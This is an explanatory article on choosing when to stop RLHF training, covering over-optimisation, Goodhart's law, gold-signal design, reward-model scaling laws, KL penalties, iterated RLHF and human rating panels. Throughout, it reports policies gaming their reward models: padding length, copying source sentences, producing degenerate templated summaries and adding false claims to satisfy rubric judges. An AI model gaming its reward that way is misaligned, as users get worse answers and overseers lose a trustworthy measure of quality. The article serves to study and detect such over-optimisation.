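# Deciding when to stop an RLHF run: human panels, held-out reward models and independent LLM judges as gold signals

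## Why the training reward cannot say when to stop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness, tact or clarity. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that score highly on those predictions. Later work followed the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, and the method became widely known with ChatGPT later that year.

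An RLHF run has no natural end. The training reward can keep rising for as long as training continues, but past some point the model's answers stop improving or get worse while the reward still climbs, a problem called over-optimisation. The developers have to decide when to stop the run and which version of the model to keep, and they can't do this from the training reward alone.

### How a run works

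Training starts from a language model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers so that it can already answer questions. It then proceeds in three steps. The sizes below are InstructGPT's, as reported in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

1. **Comparisons.** The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this.
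2. **The reward model.** Developers train a model on those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. In the usual formulation, the chance that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores: a difference of 1 means 73%, a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself and no particular value marks a response as good enough.
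3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model in training, now called the policy, writes responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then the cycle repeats.

The training reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise. Many papers call it the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals, so in practice deciding when to stop means choosing a checkpoint.

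Besides counting training steps, developers track how far a run has gone by its KL distance (from Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the initial model's. To estimate it in nats, they sample responses from the policy, subtract each response's natural log probability under the initial model from its natural log probability under the policy, and average the differences. If the policy's typical response is now a hundred times as probable as it was at the start, the KL distance is about 4.6 nats.

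Most runs also subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward:

objective = training reward − β × KL distance

A large β, the weight on the KL penalty, keeps the policy near its starting point. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the penalty is meant to keep the policy's text similar to the reward model's training data, where the reward model's errors should be small.

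Even with the KL penalty, somebody has to decide when to stop. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the penalty's strength, β, and scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. Quality depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made quality level off sooner, much as stopping early would have done. Lambert, however, expects a stronger penalty to do some good even at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings, so the question is open. Either way, somebody has to choose β, which is much the same problem as choosing when to stop.

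Much recent work replaces the reward model with an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to grade responses, usually against a rubric of weighted criteria written for each prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the criteria include whether there are exactly five, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the writing is engaging. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

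*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes training on rubric rewards as standard for tasks whose answers can't simply be checked. Waiting for such a reward to approach its 100% ceiling can mean stopping too late. In the paper's medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the training reward averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, but by then a stronger judge already rated the policy below its earlier best.

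### Over-optimisation is not overfitting

Over-optimisation here means continued optimisation that raises the training reward while true quality stalls or falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proposes a stricter test, which requires that the training reward rose and independently assessed quality fell between two successive checkpoints. Wahi grants that a policy can also exploit a scoring error without getting worse, so the wider definition includes stalls.

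An RLHF team cannot detect over-optimisation by holding back some prompts and scoring the policy's responses to them with the same reward model. The reward model makes the same mistakes on those prompts, so if long answers earn undeserved points on the training prompts, they earn them on the new ones too. Held-out prompts would reveal a policy that had memorised its training prompts. That problem resembles ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, and the standard cure is to stop training when the score on held-out examples starts to fall.

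Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) effectively ran this check in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, in some runs using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) to supply the reward. Every 25 steps, they had both the training judge and a panel of three stronger models grade responses to 300 unseen prompts per subject. On those prompts, the weak judge's score peaked at the end of the run or one measurement earlier, while the panel's score peaked mid-run. Yang and colleagues used prompts from a different benchmark, further from the training data, and the training judge's score still rose after the stronger judge's had started to fall.

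So the policies did generalise to new prompts, but part of what they had learned was how to satisfy one particular judge. Lambert makes the same distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation. In overfitting, the two curves measure the same task on different data, whereas in over-optimisation the measure never quite matched what people wanted.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can count as a special case, in which the measure is the score on a finite sample. Holding out data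 fixes only that special case.

Goodhart's law describes an effect but doesn't specify its cause. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, following a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The two that matter most for deciding when to stop are noise in the measure and optimisation that takes the policy outside the range where the measure works, and they have opposite implications.

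### Noise alone gives no reason to stop

Suppose that a response's training reward is its true quality X plus an error Z, that the error is independent of the quality, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues give the average quality of the responses that earn a training reward of r:

E[X | r] = E[X] + (r − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the slope from regressing quality, X, on training reward, X + Z. Because the error Z is independent of X, the covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X), and the variance of X + Z is the sum of the two variances. If quality and error vary equally, the slope is one half, so four more points of training reward bring two more points of quality on average. If the error's variance is a quarter of the quality's, the slope is 0.8. Responses score highly partly because they are good and partly because the error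 happens to favour them, and optimisation selects for both. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drafting a basketball team on height alone.

The slope is always positive, so every further step improves quality, though by less than it raises the training reward. The gap between the two widens throughout such a run, but that is no reason to stop. On these assumptions, the best checkpoint is the one with the highest training reward.

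The assumption that errors are normal matters a great deal, though. If the error has thick tails, so that huge errors are rare but not very rare, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and pushing for higher scores selects for them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the correlation between the measure and the goal among only the top-scoring candidates. With normal errors, this correlation shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, it can turn negative, and further optimisation then does harm. Their rough rule for thick-tailed errors is that selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counter-productive even when the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99.

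Kwa and colleagues reach a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty. If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty raises quality without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high training reward while being no better than the initial model. They then examined two open reward models by sampling scores and searching for token sequences with extreme scores, and the distributions appeared light-tailed. This is evidence against heavy-tailed error as the usual cause of overoptimization, at least for reward models like these two. However, they think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption.

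### Leaving the range of the comparisons

Answer length is an example of how a reward model's error can depend on what the policy does. Gao and colleagues use this example, but the figures here are invented. Suppose the comparisons covered answers of 50 to 300 words, and people nearly always preferred the longer answer because it left less out. A reward model can fit such data very well by adding a fixed amount of reward per word. The policy's answers start at around 200 words and get longer during reinforcement learning. Up to 300 words, training reward and quality rise together. At 600 words, the reward model is extrapolating and still adds the same amount per word, although readers already have what they need. At 1,200 words, training reward is the highest of the run, but most readers would prefer the answer the policy gave at the start.

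Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Rubrics can also encourage long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, and 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or free of some fault. As training went on, responses grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

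Testing the reward model beforehand gives little protection, because held-out comparisons measure its accuracy on the kind of response that people compared, and the policy is moving away from those. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the error "decision-dependent" because optimisation itself changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

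Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to be the main reason quality fell in their experiments (the next section describes the curve). They argue by elimination, since well-behaved noise cannot make quality fall. They set aside deliberate manipulation of the reward model because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, but that assumption is hard to apply to current models.

Wahi argues that the danger can begin very close to the initial model, because a scoring error may lie so near the starting point that a small change is enough to shift probability onto it. In one run from *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained on legal questions, the KL distance stayed below 0.01 between steps 15 and 45 of 476. Over those steps the training reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. The drop amounts to 14 questions, so its exact size means little. The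 comparison at the end of training is much firmer. Of 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 changed from wrong to right. A cap on KL distance would have had to be extremely tight to prevent even the early loss.

### What a gold signal has to be

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into parts:

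judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias includes preferences such as those for long or flattering answers. A constant bias is harmless, as Wahi points out, because it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Bias is a problem when the policy can increase it, because the training reward shows only the sum of quality and bias. If the reward rises by one point between two checkpoints, quality may have risen by one point with the bias unchanged, or quality may have fallen by one while the bias rose by two. Scoring more prompts measures the sum more precisely but does not distinguish between these cases.

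Telling them apart requires a second measurement, the gold signal, which is the best available measure of quality that the developers keep out of training. "Gold" means a stronger reference, not necessarily the truth. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold signal is the truth by construction, because their gold reward model produced the preference labels. They acknowledge that real labels can miss what people intend. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their panel is not ground truth. Its members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for error.

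A gold signal has to be kept out of training. If its scores feed back into the reward, the policy will start to exploit the gold signal's errors as well as those in the original reward. Even picking the best of twenty checkpoints by gold score selects slightly for errors that happen to raise a checkpoint's score, but training on the signal would select for them at every step.

The gold signal also has to be closer to the goal than the training reward is, or a disagreement between the two would not show which one to believe. People train on the worse measure mostly because it costs less. Yang and colleagues' gold judge costs 20 times as much as their training judge, so they could afford to run it every 20 steps on a fixed set of prompts, but not on every response that the policy wrote in training.

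Finally, the gold judge's errors have to differ from those of the training reward. A gold judge that always scores five points too low still gives its highest score to the right checkpoint. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they treat a falling gold score alongside a rising training reward as a sign of over-optimisation, because a fixed bias in either judge cannot make one score fall while the other rises. They concede that the argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes. If the gold judge and the training reward both overrate long answers, the gold score may keep rising after quality has begun to fall, however accurate the gold judge was on the initial model's responses. Mahmoud and colleagues drew their three judges from different model families to make this less likely, but they do not rule out that the panel shares some failures with the judges used in training.

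## How the gold score rises, peaks and falls

Tracing a full gold curve with human judges is expensive, because checkpoints differ only slightly and every point on the curve needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in 2022 by using a large reward model instead of human judges.

### The experiment

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. A tenth of the pairs were held back for validation, and the rest were used to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each of these supplied the training reward for a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, while the 6-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score.

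They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that restrains how far each update can move the policy. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy at all: the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Picking winners still changes the distribution of responses that come out, so best-of-n has a KL distance too, given by a simple formula:

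KL distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 1,000 responses is about 5.9 nats from the initial policy, and the best of 60,000 is about 10.

With both methods the gold score rose and later fell while the training reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues wrote the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance, and found that a different formula fitted each method:

- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)
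- best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

R is the gold score minus the initial policy's average, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast the score climbs, and b sets how strongly further distance counteracts that climb.

The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose after seeing results up to n = 1,000, went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of a run, where its slope is infinite, but a version without that flaw extrapolated much worse.

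The curve is also smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For one riddle in the paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling answer about tornadoes, with nearly four times the sponge's training reward but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. This ranking is harmless in an experiment that defines gold scores as the truth, but it would matter in a real run.

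### Where the peak lies

The gold peak is where the slope of R is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives

d* = exp(a/b − 1), with height R* = b d*

For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which gives

d* = a/(2b), with height R* = a²/(4b)

(One of the paper's captions gives a/(2b) as the maximum score. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

In a hypothetical reinforcement learning run with a = 1 and b = 0.3, a/b − 1 is 2.33, so the gold score peaks at d* = e^2.33 ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106 nats. At that point, the policy scores about 3.1 standard deviations above where it started.

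The peak's position is very sensitive to b because it depends exponentially on a/b. If b were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak would move to d* = 20.1, a KL divergence of about 400 nats, and its height would rise to 5.0. A peak extrapolated from a fit to the early part of a run will therefore probably be wrong by a large factor.

### What it costs to miss the peak

Substituting d = u d* into the reinforcement learning formula removes both constants. The share of the peak gain that remains at u times the peak distance is

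R/R* = u(1 − log u)

| Stopping distance, as a multiple of d* | KL distance in the invented run | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 nats | 85% |
| 0.8 | 68 nats | 98% |
| 1 | 106 nats | 100% |
| 1.2 | 153 nats | 98% |
| 1.5 | 239 nats | 89% |
| 2 | 425 nats | 61% |
| 2.72 (e) | 786 nats | 0% |

These multiples translate roughly into training steps. Without a KL penalty, KL distance in these runs grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so d grew approximately in proportion to the steps. A run whose gold score peaks at step 1,000 would have about 85% of its peak gain at step 500 and about 61% at step 2,000. By about step 2,700 the gain would be gone, and further training would make the model worse than the initial one.

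Stopping late therefore loses more of the gain than stopping early when the stopping point is off by a given factor. Stopping at half the right distance loses 15% of the gain, and stopping at twice the right distance loses 39%. When the error is a fixed number of steps, stopping late loses slightly less, with 11% lost at 500 steps late and 15% at 500 steps early. A team that predicts the peak is likely to be off by a factor, for the reason given above, so it is safer to stop before the predicted peak. A team that measures the gold score during the run has less reason to worry about a few extra steps, particularly as it can return to a saved checkpoint.

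The curve is also very flat near its peak. Between 0.8 and 1.2 times the peak distance, the policy keeps about 98% of the maximum gain, so finding the exact peak helps little.

Missing the peak loses more of the gold score with best-of-n. Its formula gives R/R* = u(2 − u), a parabola, so the score is only 75% of its peak value at half the peak distance and zero at twice the peak distance.

### Plateaus and dips

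A plateau is a period when the gold score stays level while training continues, and a dip is a period when it falls. They have different causes, but measurement noise can make one look like the other.

Gao and colleagues connect the constants a and b in their formulas to noise and extrapolation, the two mechanisms described earlier. The training reward grew roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which the constant a is smaller than that slope measures how much of the optimisation went into selecting noise. Extrapolation accounts for most of the b term, which bends the gold score curve down. On this account, a dip in the gold score means that training against the reward model is now making the policy's responses worse, and that more of it will make them worse still.

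A plateau in the gold score is harder to interpret. If the training reward and the KL distance have levelled off too, the policy has probably just stopped changing. If the training reward is still rising, the gold score may be near its peak and about to fall. In the invented run, the gold score stays within 2% of its peak from 68 to 153 nats of KL distance, and few gold signals could detect a change that small.

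The third possibility is that the comparisons contain no more information. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work this out for a simplified model in which response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL distance of at most K, no method can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term comes from a simple count. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the comparisons reveal nothing about any others. The best that any method can do is pick the best of those, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. Once K passes the data term, moving further from the initial policy cannot raise the ceiling.

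In either of the last two cases, further training brings no gain that the gold signal can detect, and it moves the policy closer to any later fall in the gold score. This favours keeping a checkpoint from early in the plateau.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave later and higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could keep the coefficient a the same for all sizes, while b fell smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Because of the exponential, a modest fall in b moves the peak to a much larger KL distance. In the invented run, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 nearly quadrupled that distance. Gao and colleagues interpret the falling b as the reward model becoming more robust outside its training range.

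**Amount of comparison data.** More comparisons also gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, barely below the 0.693 expected from guessing, whereas one pass over 8,000 brought it down to 0.655. The authors suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand the same amount of optimisation, whatever their size and data, and found weak evidence for this.

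They couldn't find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data, a gap Aouad and colleagues set out to fill. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their training reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found the peak gold score for each using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew linearly with √(log M), as their theory predicts. With noise-free labels, this fit explained 97% to 99% of the variance, while growth proportional to M explained at most 57%. For the smallest reward model, log M fit almost as well as √(log M) (99.0% against 99.2%), so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

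The theoretical ceiling on the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, which would raise the ceiling by about 40% if every comparison were relevant to every prompt.

Aouad and colleagues also recommend letting the KL budget grow in proportion to log M. This is useful as a description of the trend, but not as a limit in nats for a PPO run, because log M is under 13 even for 300,000 comparisons and reinforcement learning runs often go far beyond that before their gold score falls. They also didn't train any policy with reinforcement learning. Besides best-of-n, they tested only an idealised substitute, which reweights a fixed pool of sampled responses by their training reward.

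**Policy size.** Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance and had almost the same gap between training reward and gold score. Gao and colleagues had expected a stronger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. Two sizes are limited evidence. The larger policy also covered less KL distance in the same number of steps, so a step count that suited one policy would not have suited the other.

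### KL penalties and KL limits

The KL distance at the peak was very stable across policy sizes, which might seem to justify setting a KL limit once and doing without the gold signal. A KL penalty is a soft version of such a limit, and the formulas help explain why it acted like early stopping in these experiments.

Suppose the training reward is c × d for some constant c. With a penalty of weight β, the policy is trying to maximise

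c d − β d²

which is highest at d = c/(2β). The policy moves away from its starting point until it reaches that distance, and then it stays there. If the gold score depends only on distance, as Gao and colleagues found, then the penalised run follows the same gold curve as an unpenalised one and simply comes to rest partway along. For the invented run with c = 1, a β of 0.048 would bring it to rest at the gold peak. Half that β would take it to twice the distance, where only 61% of the gain is left, and the gold score would settle there and look like a plateau. To choose β correctly, one has to know d* already.

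Unlike stopping early, the penalty raised the training reward at a given KL distance without improving the gold score, which widened the proxy-gold gap. PPO also restrains the size of each update, which slows the growth of KL distance. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, though Gao and colleagues say they don't know why.

A more basic problem with a fixed limit is that KL distance counts every change in the policy's output, whether or not it affects quality. A policy can drift a long way without affecting either reward model's score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. KL distance also grows at very different rates under different methods. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy and its distance grows only with log n, so it would need about e¹⁰⁷ responses per prompt to reach the invented run's 106 nats. Reinforcement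 learning builds each update on the last and moves steadily away from the initial policy. It takes far more nats both to improve and to over-optimise, so a limit that suits one method is meaningless for the other. The two methods look much more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold score against training reward, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores and reaches a higher peak gold score.

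Even within reinforcement learning, the right KL limit may differ between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The middle policy over-optimised severely at KL distances that the smallest and largest tolerated. They conclude that KL budgets depend on the model, which seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size. But they ran each setting only once and concede that chance may explain part of the pattern. The two experiments also used different training objectives, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

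KL distance is still useful for catching runs that have become unstable. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search over training settings that abandons a trial when KL distance grows by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row, or when training reward drops sharply or stays at zero. These rules can catch a run in which optimisation itself is failing, but they would miss one that is over-optimising smoothly, with a rising reward and a slowly growing KL distance.

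### The same curve with another algorithm

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found a similar rise and fall on a smaller scale. Their method turns best-of-n into a training algorithm: the policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, the developers fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, and the cycle repeats. They ran both RAFT and PPO against two weak reward models, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used a 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold signal. The gold score rose and then fell with both algorithms, but it fell much less with the better of the two training reward models.

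Dong and colleagues also found that the gold score typically dropped once the training reward had slowed down or begun to oscillate around a fixed level, so they recommend stopping early. The common practice of training until the reward converges may therefore stop too late. In their main experiments, they counted a run as converged when the reward had hovered around one level for three iterations in a row. Their later observation suggests that the gold score may already be falling by then.

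The observation comes from a short appendix covering two training reward models, and the gold model agreed with only about 76% of held-out human preferences. The gold score can also start falling before the training reward flattens. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the training reward kept climbing long after the gold score peaked. A flattening reward is a good reason to check the gold score, but the run may have stopped improving even while the reward is still climbing.

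All these gold signals are reward models and may share errors with the reward models they check. Runs that train on LLM judges' scores need separate evidence.

### Repeating the whole procedure

If over-optimisation comes from leaving the range of the comparisons, the natural remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current responses, train a new reward model and carry on. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what this could achieve. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same. Each round then gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

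R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Splitting a run into k rounds raises the final score by b d log k over a single round of the same total length. In the invented run, splitting the distance of 10.3 into three rounds would raise the final score from 3.1 to 6.5. Each added round helps less, because log k rises by 0.69 with the second round, 0.41 with the third and 0.29 with the fourth. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

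In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, they added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they scored responses to 2,000 unseen prompts with the gold model. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Even with a policy this small, gold scoring took about 18 hours per seed, on top of about 35 hours for everything else.

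In the first round, the gold score collapsed and fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial model each round kept positive gold scores even at those distances. The gap between training reward and gold score narrowed from round to round. For most methods, the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

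Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Having more data explains part of that advantage, but it can't explain all of the improvement, because reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first round's model. Their comparisons now covered the kind of response an optimised policy writes, so they should have prevented the collapse if extrapolation had caused it.

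The formula for k rounds assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended. Wolf and colleagues tried this, and it did worst. The policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. This isn't quite a fair test of the formula, because it assumes short rounds and these ran to 6,000 steps regardless of the gold score. Restarting every round from the initial model was the most reliable choice, though it discards what the previous policy learned.

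They also tried a compromise, starting each round from a blend of the last round's starting and final weights. On average, results improved steadily from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had over-optimised badly did not recover. Stopping late is therefore riskier for a team that plans to continue from its current policy than for one that will start again, because new comparisons and a better reward model may not undo the damage.

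## Using a panel of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges to save money. By then, OpenAI researchers had published two experiments in which people judged the optimised policies directly. In the 2019 experiment, the judges rewarded copying, which the researchers hadn't wanted. In the 2020 experiment, the judges detected over-optimisation that the training reward did not show.

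### Two early experiments

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from Scale AI supplied the comparisons. In some runs, the researchers kept collecting comparisons during training and also used labellers to track progress. At a steady rate, they showed labellers two responses from the initial model and two from the current policy, and recorded how often the policy won. The win rate was a human gold signal, except that the researchers then added those judgements to the reward model's training data.

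For the final evaluation, three labellers chose the best summary of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided the winner. The policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but taking the first three sentences of the text did better, at 97% and 89%. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check, so someone watching only the win rate would have seen no reason to stop the run.

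The follow-up project managed its labellers more closely and measured what happens when optimisation goes too far. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. Each point on the resulting curve is therefore a separate run with its own penalty, rather than a checkpoint from a single run. Three policies trained on this reward model ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the initial model, and the experiment included one at 250 nats.

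With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, their preference fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The paper only graphs this curve, without stating the KL distance of the peak or the size of the fall. For their final policies, trained on a later reward model, the researchers chose a KL penalty that left them at 14 and 18 nats. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries. That makes some sense as a warning level, since a reward model's training data contains few examples that it scores higher, but it comes from one experiment.

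Readers needed little skill to reject the summaries at 250 nats. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and others follow the same template for a broken fridge and a jealous girlfriend, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post. This is the easiest kind of over-optimisation to detect, and a few minutes of reading would have been enough to decide to stop the run.

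Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge best-of-n samples, and at the same average training reward, labellers rated best-of-n and PPO about equally, although PPO had moved much further in KL distance. Gao and colleagues later found much the same thing with their reward model as judge, so at least this result doesn't depend on using a model for the gold signal.

### How far people agree

Two careful people often disagree about which summary is better. On summaries from one supervised model, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement depended heavily on how different the summaries were. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when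 one came from the supervised model and the other from a person. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed beforehand.

Disagreement of this kind flattens the gold curve but doesn't move its peak. Suppose each rater picks the truly better response with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

A = q² + (1 − q)², so that 2q − 1 = √(2A − 1)

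If a checkpoint's response is truly better than the baseline's on a share w of prompts, the panel's expected win rate is

wq + (1 − w)(1 − q) = ½ + (2q − 1)(w − ½)

With 73% agreement, 2q − 1 is 0.68, so a true difference of ten points between two checkpoints appears as about seven. With 65% agreement it appears as between five and six. The panel needs more judgements to see the difference, but the best checkpoint still has the highest expected win rate. (The formula treats every pair as equally hard, which real pairs aren't.)

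Using more raters per item helps somewhat. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels instead of one, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But adding raters doesn't help with an error that all of them make. The copied summaries are an example, since those results were already majority votes.

### Choosing the raters

The panel should exclude anyone who labelled the training comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same people who labelled its training data, because training gives the policy an incentive to exploit quirks in their labelling. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist raised the same concern about *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), whose final evaluation seemed to use the training labellers. Nostalgebraist argued that labellers will naturally favour a model trained on their own judgements over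 one that wasn't.

According to OpenAI's summary, the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies ended up writing the longest ones the task allowed. If the same labellers then judge the result, their preference for length affects both training and evaluation.

The usual precedent for using separate raters is InstructGPT, which was also judged by labellers who had produced none of its training data. Their preferences among the models were similar to the training labellers'. This is good evidence that the policy had not merely learned the habits of a few dozen individuals. It is much weaker evidence that the policy had not learned habits most raters share, which probably include a preference for long or confident answers.

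Raters also have to be able to check the answer. Lay readers can tell whether a summary matches a short post, but a legal or medical answer needs a rater with enough expertise to notice errors. For questions of values, expertise may be the wrong qualification, and Stiennon and colleagues suggest hiring people from the groups the model will affect.

The team should train and select raters before the real work starts. Stiennon and colleagues put new labellers through a paid trial on shared comparisons, telling them for some items which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept those who met thresholds for speed and agreement. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the project and paid them by the hour, which removes one incentive to rush. However, the more strictly a team selects for agreement, the more its panel reproduces the team's own judgement, including its blind spots.

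### Running the comparisons

The panel should compare every checkpoint's responses with those of one fixed baseline on the same prompts. If the panel instead compares each checkpoint with the one before it, the pairs are very similar, so agreement is poor, and errors accumulate when the team chains the results together. A fixed baseline avoids both problems if it is about as good as the policy. Once a checkpoint wins 96% of comparisons, as Ziegler and colleagues' policy did, the panel has almost no room to show that a later one is better. Stiennon and colleagues' policies won 61% to 70% against human-written summaries, a range where the win rate can still rise or fall.

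The interface should hide which model wrote each response and show the two responses in random order. Wen and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, also never showed a rater the same question twice, because someone who has already worked through a question will judge the next answer to it better. Each batch should mix several checkpoints, so that rater fatigue or a new rater affects them all alike.

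The written instructions have to cover any behaviour the team would regret rewarding. Ziegler and colleagues' instructions left out copying, and the policy learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues listed qualities in rough order of importance, with faithfulness to the post, clarity and accuracy above brevity and style. They also had labellers write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, which revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The instructions should stay the same for the whole run, because changing them partway through can create or remove a peak in the panel's scores.

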